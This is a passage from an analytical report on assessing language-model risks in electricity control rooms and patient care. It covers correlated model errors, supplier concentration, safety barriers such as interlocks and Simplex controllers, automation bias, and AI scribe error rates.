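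If a supplier updates every customer at once, as CrowdStrike did in 2024, all 20 control rooms receive the update on the same day. If the update doubled the model's error rate, a single control room could put the increase down to chance. Together, the 20 would see about 38 wrong drafts a week instead of 19, which would almost never happen by chance. Distributors that share a model can therefore detect a bad update sooner than those that don't, provided they report their errors to someone who adds them up.

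### The beta-factor method

Reliability engineers often estimate common-mode failures with the beta-factor method, which IEC 61508 includes for duplicated safety equipment. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that affect both components at once, and that the rest occur independently. If each component fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

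Suppose the distributor has a second model check every draft, and each model is wrong 1 time in 200, so p is 0.005. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 draft in 40,000. If they share 10% of their errors, both would be wrong on a fraction 0.0005 + 0.0045² of drafts, or about 1 in 1,900.

| Share of errors in common (β) | Both models wrong | Per 10,000 drafts a year |
|---|---|---|
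| 0% | 1 in 40,000 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1 in 13,400 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,900 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 25 |
| 100% | 1 in 200 | 50 |

Shared errors soon account for most joint failures. If β is 10%, adding a second model can cut undetected errors by a factor of ten at most. Halving both models' error rates would then only halve the joint failures, whereas it would cut them to a quarter if the errors were independent.

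The formula slightly understates the benefit of cross-checking, because two models that are both wrong may give different answers, and an engineer who compared them would notice a problem. It is also crude for large groups, since it treats every shared cause as affecting every member.

Language models lack the service records that engineers can use to estimate β for relays and valves, so the best available evidence comes from benchmark answers.

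### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

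Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. A distributor that wants a second opinion might buy the two best models on the market, which may be especially likely to share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues note that a concurrent study by Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

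Models from different suppliers may not fail independently. In one study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

In the same study, models also marked each other's answers. The markers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a marker accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. This is one more reason not to rely on one language model to approve another's switching orders.

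However, an assessor cannot use the 60% as β, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same question. Suppose that when one model gets a draft wrong, the other also gets it wrong 25% of the time, and that in 60% of those cases they make the same error. The models would then share 15% of their errors, and comparing the drafts would miss seven or eight wrong orders a year. The distributor can measure both the 25% and the 60% by running the two models on its own past requests.

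A switching order can also go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question with three wrong answers, so two models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. But both models would probably use the same network diagram, and if it were out of date, they could both name the same wrong feeder. A benchmark of general knowledge would not reveal this risk.

### Algorithmic monoculture

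Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that every farmer has planted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can have its own evaluator draw up the list, or it can buy a more accurate one from a vendor whose algorithm gives every customer the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that both firms would rationally choose, even though both would do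 better on average with separate evaluators.

A shared list harms whichever firm hires second, because that firm repeats the other's mistake instead of having a fresh chance to spot a good candidate whom the other overlooked.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a list is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

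| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 1.236 instead of 1.241, a loss of less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much overall welfare can fall in a related hiring market. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there, but leaves open whether the same is true in other market models.

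The theorem also requires firms to compete for the same candidates. It could apply to banks choosing among the same borrowers, but two distributors do not compete for switching orders.

Individuals may suffer more than the average suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not all of the 20% is error. In lending, though, a borrower wrongly rejected by one bank's model might also be rejected by every other bank.

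### Supplier concentration in finance

The Financial Stability Board considers the surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority among the richest public sources on dependence on AI suppliers. In 2024, the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of UK firms' mentions of model providers, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of mentions of cloud providers. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17%.

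These percentages do not measure how much work each model does or how much losing it would disrupt a firm. Firms gave a high materiality rating to only about 16% of the uses that outside suppliers had implemented, so although concentration was rising quickly in 2024, it was mostly in work that firms considered less important.

Two banks with different model providers may still share a cloud provider or a chip supplier without knowing it. If 20 operators used 20 different models on the same cloud, and 10% of the outages began in the cloud, all 20 would lose their models at the same time about once every three years. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

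Officials have become more worried since then. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Board, urged firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026). His main concern was cyber attacks. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that European Central Bank research published in November found that institutions can face shared risks from the same technology even when they use it for different tasks.

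### Second suppliers, local models and manual work

A second supplier is most useful against outages. If each supplier is down 1 day in 100 and their outages are independent, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If 10% of their outages have shared causes, both will be down about once in two and a half years, which is still far less often than the three or four days a year expected with one supplier. But the distributor has to test the second model as thoroughly as the main one, and the standby might not have enough capacity if all 20 distributors switched to it on the same morning. The Board adds that using too many suppliers can make a firm's systems hard to manage.

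A distributor could instead download a model whose developer has released the weights and run it on its own computers. It would then decide when to update, and could keep the old version in case the new one was worse. It would also have to maintain the hardware and security itself. If the other 19 distributors downloaded the same model, all 20 would still share its mistakes.

Neither remedy does much about errors that different models share, but people and conventional software are less likely to make the same ones. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms using outside AI for important work plan to switch suppliers or continue the service by hand. If an engineer needs 45 minutes to write a switching order, the control room would need about 20 hours of skilled work a day. The fallback should also work if the operator has to cut its outside connections.

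Manual work helps only after someone notices a reason to switch to it. A program that checks every draft against fixed rules is useful before then, and it is probably a better purchase than a second language model for catching mistakes that models share.

### The case for a few well-tested models

Some would reply that a few well-tested models are safer than many weak ones, and shared testing supports this argument. Twenty distributors using the same version could show in less than a week that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, while one distributor would need nearly four months. After six months without an error, the group could support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 33,000 drafts, compared with 1 in 1,700 for a single distributor. Their networks differ, so each would still need some testing of its own.

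Better accuracy could also outweigh the danger of a shared fault. Suppose the 20 distributors can either use 20 separate models that get 1 draft in 200 wrong or share one that gets 1 in 2,000 wrong. With the barriers and outage sizes assumed earlier, the shared model would reduce the group's expected loss from about 260,000 customer-hours a year to 26,000. If a shared fault occurred once in 20 years, it would have to cause a loss of about 4.7 million customer-hours to cancel that benefit, which is slightly less than the 5 million lost in one wide blackout.

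The shared model is therefore the better choice if a common fault would cause only scattered local outages, but a poor choice if the fault could black out two regions on the same day. A regulator that gives extra weight to rare, very large losses would want a wider margin than this calculation provides.

Distributors can keep much of the benefit and reduce the danger by taking updates at different times. If one installs each new version a week before the rest, the other 19 avoid any fault that shows up in that week. This works only if the supplier announces changes and keeps the old version running. The Board reports that some large banks have updated their contracts to require notice of changes.

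### The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) calls on the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. One of its main arguments is that only a handful of companies build the foundation models that other sectors depend on, so a vulnerability in one model can spread to everything built on it. The proposed sector includes model developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

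CISA has proposed four tests for designating a new critical infrastructure sector. The sector must provide common functions to the economy, government or society, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate to manage its risks, and it must benefit from the coordination that designation brings. If AI qualified, the government would choose a lead agency, decide which companies belong to the sector, and develop security standards and ways to share information. CyberScoop reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead on cyber threats. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* notes that this could be awkward because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy.

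The existing rules do seem to have a gap. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to attacks on data centres. The case that a disruption would be debilitating is weaker. *The Invisible Backbone* gives many examples of AI in government, defence, finance and energy, but a bank that uses a model every day may still manage without it for a week.

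In SC Media, Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, a data security company, supports designation but does not want it to become a "regulatory hammer" that slows adoption. He would put more effort into recovering from attacks, a service his company sells.

The proposal mostly concerns attacks, and a designation would not reveal whether two models leave out the same earthing step. Designation could still help with ordinary errors if the lead agency recorded which models each operator relies on and collected the operators' error reports, since no distributor can do that alone.

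## Limiting the harm one error can do in industrial control

A distributor can limit how much of its own equipment any one mistake can affect, though it can do little about mistakes that its model shares with other companies' models. Most of the methods for limiting the damage are older than language models.

### The levels of an industrial network

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts computers and devices into levels by how close they are to the machinery. CISA and its partners use it to show where AI typically runs.

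| Level | What is there | AI that the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, breakers | Devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervision of one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and historical records | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
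| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data |

A program's level shows where it runs, but not which equipment its output can affect. A model that drafts orders can run on an office server at level 4, but its order will open a breaker at level 0 once a dispatcher approves it.

### The December 2025 principles

CISA and its partners, including the Australian Signals Directorate, built their guidance around four principles. The first is that operators should understand AI, which includes knowing how it can fail in a plant, checking that suppliers designed it securely, and training staff. People who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, so the agencies suggest teaching them to check its output against another source, such as a voltage reading.

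The second principle is to consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job. In the agencies' worked example, a company wants a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and cuts downtime by 25%. The example lists only one error, replacing equipment too early. It omits failures that the system does not predict, which could easily be worse. The principle also covers contracts, under which a supplier should tell the operator if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice.

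Third, operators should assign responsibilities, audit the system, and test it away from live equipment before using it. They should also set performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to working without AI. The agencies concede that current AI standards mostly suit office IT.

The fourth principle is to build in oversight and failsafes. Operators should list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, define safe operating limits, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. NSA (2025) advises operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

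The agencies judge that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate. They mean physical safety, which probably covers more decisions than it seems to. For example, a model that drafts a switching order also decides whether to include the earthing step, which protects the crew. Unless something else checks for that step, the model has in effect made a safety decision.

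### Advice only and one-way data flow

Six designs, ordered roughly from weak to strong, can limit the damage from a wrong output. In the weakest, the model only gives advice, so its errors cannot reach the equipment unless a person acts on them. This loses much of the time the model could save, because the engineer still writes the order. The design fails when people follow bad advice, or when the model leaves out something that nobody else is looking for.

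One-way data flow prevents the model from sending anything back to the plant. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without a standing connection between them. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, can enforce this. A faulty or hijacked model then can't operate a breaker, although a dispatcher can still copy an incorrect draft from it into the control system. However, the model works from a copy of the data that may be out of date, so it may miss a breaker that opened five minutes ago, and staff have to transfer its output back to the plant themselves.

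The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) warns that a badly installed diode can drop the handshakes that devices use to set up a connection. There may also be a second route into the plant that bypasses the diode. Castellanos, of the security company Binary Defense, writes in the trade magazine *POWER* that most utilities are less isolated than they assume and that audits frequently find undisclosed connections.

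### Command limits and independent safety systems

A conventional program can reject any draft order that breaks a written rule, such as one without an earthing step. Engineers have to write the rules and keep them current, and the program will sometimes reject an unusual order needed during a storm. The program also cannot stop an order that follows every rule but names the wrong feeder.

If 30 of the control room's 50 wrong drafts a year lack a step that the program checks for, the program would reject those 30 and leave 20 for the reviewers. If reviewers caught 90% of the 20 and interlocks blocked 95% of the ones they missed, harmful events would fall from 0.25 to 0.1 a year. But reviewers may already catch most drafts with a missing step. If the five drafts that used to get past them were all among the remaining 20, harmful events would stay at 0.25 a year and the program would save only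 reviewing time.

An independent safety system responds to the physical state of the equipment, not the wording of the command. An interlock that prevents a breaker from energising an earthed line works whether the command came from a model, a tired engineer or an attacker. Such a system needs its own sensors, wiring and regular tests, and it may occasionally block a safe action. It protects only against hazards its designers foresaw, so it may not stop a command that cuts power to the wrong 1,000 homes.

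The model must also be unable to change the safety system. This is harder to guarantee than it used to be, because CISA and its partners expect that suppliers will sell devices with AI that can change how equipment is controlled. An electricity distributor that buys a new protective relay should check that no AI feature can alter the relay's settings. A language model's errors can also get into the safety system if engineers use the model to write the interlock's program.

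### The Simplex architecture

In a process that runs continuously, blocking a bad command may not be enough, because something still has to control the plant. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture provides a second controller for this purpose. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

One way to limit the harm is to pair a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. The high-performance controller, which could be an AI model, normally runs the plant, although nobody has proved it safe. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the simpler controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a separation of capability from authority,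 because the AI can propose any action but keeps control only while the decision module allows it.

Consider a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. The level can rise by 0.5 metres a minute, the simple controller needs two minutes to close the inlet, and the decision module checks the level once a minute. If H is the overflow level, r the fastest rise, and the two times are those for closing and checking, the module must switch at:

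h = H − r × (t_close + t_check) = 10 − 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 8.5 metres

The tank will not overflow whatever the AI does below 8.5 metres, but the waterworks can no longer use the top 1.5 metres in normal operation. If the valve has corroded and now takes four minutes to close, the level could reach 11 metres, and the guarantee no longer holds even though every program worked as designed.

Real plants have many more variables than one water level. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that the states from which the backup can recover are hard to describe, which limits how good the switching rule can be. Engineers also have to design a new rule for each use, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

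Simplex, in which a backup controller takes over before the main one causes harm, suits a tank better than a switching order. Once an order has energised a line that a crew is touching, a backup controller cannot undo the harm. The nearest equivalent for switching is to check each order before anyone carries it out. *GURU* (2026) arranges AI agents this way, with a rules engine that chooses between the agents and validated conventional software. An electricity distributor could use a rules engine to test each draft order, and replace any draft that fails with a conventional template.

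### Return to manual or conventional control

The most drastic remedy is to stop using the model. This ends every kind of model error, including kinds nobody anticipated, but only after someone has noticed a problem.

A threshold can prompt the decision. Suppose the distributor suspends the model after five wrong drafts in one week. At the usual rate of about one wrong draft a week, chance alone would trigger a suspension roughly once in six years. If a bad update multiplied the error rate by ten, the rule would almost certainly suspend the model within the first week. If the update only doubled the rate, suspension would take about five months on average. These figures hold only if staff find every wrong draft.

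The people who take over also have to be good at the work. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that operators usually take over when something is already wrong with the process, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. An operator who has spent years approving a machine's output is likely to have less practice. The distributor could keep its engineers in practice by having them write 1 order in 20 by hand. At 45 minutes each, those 500 orders would take 375 hours a year, which seems reasonable for a fallback that works.

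### Human approval as a barrier

The control-room example assumes that reviewers catch 90% of wrong drafts. This figure depends more on how people behave than any other in the calculation.

| Wrong drafts that reviewers catch | Drafts that get past them a year | Harmful events a year | One wide blackout every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.25 | 400 years |
| 70% | 15 | 0.75 | 133 years |
| 50% | 25 | 1.25 | 80 years |
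| 0% | 50 | 2.5 | 40 years |

If reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of 90%, harmful events rise from one every four years to five every four years.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, not working control rooms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced missed alarms, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later overlooked fewer faults when the alarm stayed silent, but they were no less likely to act on a wrong diagnosis. Approving a wrong draft is more like acting on a wrong diagnosis than overlooking a fault, so training with missed alarms may not help much.

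*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave wrong advice in a quarter of the trials. Participants overrode the wrong advice 43.8% of the time in one condition and 35.4% in another, and richer interfaces did not help them tell good advice from bad. If operators in the control room caught errors at those rates, there would be about 1.4 to 1.6 harmful events a year.

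Dispatchers would probably show less automation bias than many study participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on work that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it. Decision aids may also be worth using, since participants in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) performed better with them than under manual control.

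But dispatchers would see 1 wrong draft in 200, not 1 in 4. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research that found complacency in experts as well as novices and suggests it is more likely when a system is highly reliable. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that overreliance grew over repeated sessions, even short ones, and was worse on difficult decisions. A catch rate measured on routine orders in the first month is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

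The distributor can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting drafts with known errors, as long as software blocks any that reviewers approve. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted drafts, the true rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. This estimate may still be somewhat high, because planting 100 errors a year triples the number reviewers see and may keep them more alert.

### Why barriers must be independent

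The estimate of 0.25 harmful events a year assumes that reviewers and interlocks fail independently. Suppose that 5 of the 50 wrong drafts come from an out-of-date network diagram, and the reviewers and the interlock software both rely on that diagram. All five would get past both checks. The other 45 would cause about 0.2 harmful events a year, for a total of 5.2, or 21 times the original estimate. If the interlocks instead read the actual positions of the switches and still blocked 95% of the wrong drafts that reached them, the total would be just under 0.5.

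An assessor should trace what each barrier depends on, including its data, power supply and supplier, and the people who can switch it off. A barrier also has to be independent of the model. If the model writes both a draft and the summary that a reviewer uses to check it, the summary may well omit whatever the draft omits.

Duplicating a component does not make the copies fail independently, as the failure of the UK air traffic backup showed. According to *GURU*, the established defence in nuclear plants with digital controls is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different kinds of algorithm or sensor, because learned components are prone to correlated faults.

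Sha instead emphasized simplicity. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo says that reliability comes mainly from a simple, dependable core, and that dividing a development budget among several designs can make a system either more or less reliable. Both views support checking drafts with a program that applies fixed rules, since it is simpler than a language model and different from it.

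### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

Six agencies from five countries released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. If the drafting tool is an agent that looks up diagrams and past orders itself, this advice would apply to it, and switching orders would be hard to describe as low-risk.

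Several of the agencies' recommendations match the designs already described. Agents should work under constraints they cannot override, and should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. In the control room, that would separate opening a breaker, which a dispatcher may be able to reverse in minutes, from energising a line where a crew may be working.

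The agencies' suggestion that a second agent check tasks against policy is less convincing, given Vyas and Mercangöz's results. For high-stakes actions, though, they also want a person's approval and agreement among agents. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between components, which suits failures like the one involving the shared network diagram.

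The guidance advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. It is not binding, but it could acquire some legal force. Lawyers argue in *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (National Law Review, 2026) that such documents may come to define the duty of care that courts expect.

### Running without suppliers

Four days later CISA launched CI Fortify, a plan for keeping essential services going during a conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that the plan assumes attackers are already inside the OT network and the operator cannot trust its telephone lines, internet connection or suppliers. Operators should be able to isolate their OT and run it safely for "weeks to months". They should also practise replacing systems or moving to manual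 work in case isolation fails, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) had already set a target of three months.

An online model would be unavailable throughout. The control room would need about 1,850 hours to write every switching order by hand for three months. It could postpone routine maintenance, but an attack or a storm would create urgent work.

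A company that isolates its control systems might lose the model's help earlier than managers expect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a five-step isolation plan for a fictional transmission company. The third step cuts every connection between operational technology and other networks, two steps before complete isolation. A drafting model on a business network would then lose its live data, even if it ran on the company's own computers.

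Running the model inside the OT network would avoid that problem but create others. Isolated systems miss security updates, and staff have to move data on removable media, which can carry malicious code. Castellanos notes that restoring a system may require a licensing server outside the plant. Other hidden dependencies include shared login services and clocks set over the internet.

Duncan Greatwood, whose company Xage Security sells access controls, told Infosecurity Magazine that isolation is not enough if attackers are already inside. He is right, but the ability to work without outside systems also helps with ordinary errors. A distributor that can run for three months without its model can switch it off for a week while engineers investigate a suspicious draft. The Australian agency recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may not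 reveal every dependency.

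## Assessing language models used in patient care

A power distributor can install an interlock that blocks a dangerous command whatever the model wrote. Hospitals have some equivalents, such as pharmacy software that rejects an excessive dose, but a wrong sentence in a medical record will often affect the patient's care unless somebody notices it. An assessor therefore needs to know who reads the model's output, what that person can check it against, and how much harm an unnoticed error would do. The answers differ a good deal depending on whether the model is drafting a visit note, summarising a record for a handover or suggesting a dose.

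### Drafting a visit note

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A wrong note usually causes harm later, when another clinician relies on it and, for example, treats the patient for diabetes they do not have. The doctor who signs the note was in the room, and so has the best chance of catching the error.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe in live care at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. In 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed.

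At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. In the 960 cases for which the supplier could provide data, physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of those 400 drafts would have gone into patients' records unedited. The true number could be lower, because physicians also leave a draft unedited when they have read it and found nothing wrong, or higher, because they can correct one line and miss an error in another.

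The physicians volunteered for the pilot. They rated draft notes from their own visits, so they did not count anything that the scribe left out and they had also forgotten.

Strange errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that replaced the drug name pantoprazole with the Dutch word for plant care. At the same clinic, a patient talked about their history of cancer, and the draft advised continuing chemotherapy. The clinic caught the error, but a tired doctor could easily sign a draft like that.

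### Summarising a record for a handover

At the end of a shift, the incoming team may rely on a summary because it has no time to read the whole record. If a language model drafts the summary and leaves out an allergy or a pending test, the new team is unlikely to notice, since it has never met the patient. The outgoing clinician could catch the omission only by checking the draft before going home. After that, a nurse, a pharmacist or the patient would have to catch it.

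There is little evidence on error rates in live handovers. The nearest setting is intensive care ward rounds, where *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that different models produced notes of varying quality from the same prompt. A hospital that changes its model should therefore repeat its tests. According to the same study, omissions are common in the notes staff already write.

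*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on simulated medication histories, and 46 of 2,160 items (about 2%) were wrong. If each item in a 20-item handover summary had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of summaries would contain at least one error.

### Suggesting a dose

A wrong dose can harm a patient within minutes. In a hospital, the prescriber, the pharmacist and the nurse may each have a chance to stop it. At home, the patient may be the only person who could stop it, and may not know the normal dose.

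UpDoc, an app for people with type 2 diabetes, shows one way to limit this danger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December 2025, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record classifies the app as a drug dose calculator. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan that the patient's doctor defines, and the language model only handles the conversation.

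This keeps the model from making the most dangerous decision, but the algorithm still depends on correct data. According to FDA's summary of the device, patients can report their readings by voice or text. If a patient reported a blood glucose of 118 and the app recorded 180, even an algorithm that worked correctly would calculate the dose from the wrong reading. An assessor should check whether the app asks patients to confirm each reading.

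### Recording severity separately from frequency

Taylor and colleagues recorded how often each type of error occurred and, separately, how serious each one was on a scale of 0 to 5.

| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Rated 4 or 5 | Share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 | 7 | 11% |
| Invented information | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Real information included wrongly | 33 | 5 | 15% |
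| Bias | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Omissions were the most common error, but more of the serious errors involved invented information. A hospital that counted errors without rating their severity might focus on reducing omissions and overlook the larger source of serious errors.

A single quality score can also hide serious errors. The physicians' ratings produced a score out of 4, which fell by 0.2 for each point of severity, so a draft with one error of the worst kind would still score 3. Nineteen drafts contained a serious error, but only 11 drafts scored below 3, so at least eight of those with a serious error scored 3 or more.

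In the simulated medication histories, the scribe got 2% of items wrong, including nine dates of birth and a prawn allergy that it recorded as no known allergies. The study counted the allergy error as incorrect content rather than an omission, but the next clinician would see a patient without allergies. The 2% error rate does not reflect that consequence.

*Beyond human ears* notes that some studies report invented content in around 1% to 3% of cases, but that some count only factual inaccuracies while others also count omissions. A hospital comparing two suppliers' rates should first find out what each supplier counted.

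The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study took a median of 38 seconds to enter each severity rating, so a hospital could rate 100 drafts a month in an hour or two, plus the time to read the drafts.

### Clinicians who accept wrong advice

All three uses depend on clinicians noticing errors. The clearest experiment on this, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, is by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

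This was a simulation, it did not involve a language model, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The result still suggests that a specialist's sign-off offers less protection than it appears to.

Clinicians also relied too heavily on AI advice in trials with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The paper adds that explanations from the AI do not reliably solve the problem and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

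In a trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not, and found the two sets almost indistinguishable. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but if physicians accepted a few of the chatbot's mistakes, their notes would probably not change enough for such a test to detect.

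A hospital can plant errors to measure how often its staff catch them, as the distributor did with switching orders. It should use fictional patients in a training system, because an error planted in a real record could harm someone.

### A live study that found a benefit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that looks for clinicians' mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. The tool reads the record during a visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, or red for a problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025.

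Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Those rates are surprisingly high, and raters of the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. But because the raters did not know who had the tool, their disagreement probably affected both groups alike.

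Penda also had to persuade clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians left many red warnings unresolved. The effect grew after Penda made the tool faster, coached staff and showed clinicians how their use compared with their colleagues'. Testing only the model would not have revealed any of this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise cites a randomised study in which GPT-4 did well alone but did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning.

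Raters still found a treatment error in about a third of visits where the tool's last assessment of treatment was green. A clinician who stopped checking the treatment after seeing green would miss those errors.

Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, which is a good reason for an independent group to repeat it.

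### When a language model becomes a medical device in the United States

The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, whether or not it uses AI. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recaps the Act's criteria. In simplified form, decision-support software is excluded only if it:

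- does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitors
- displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines
- supports or advises a health professional, not a patient
- lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

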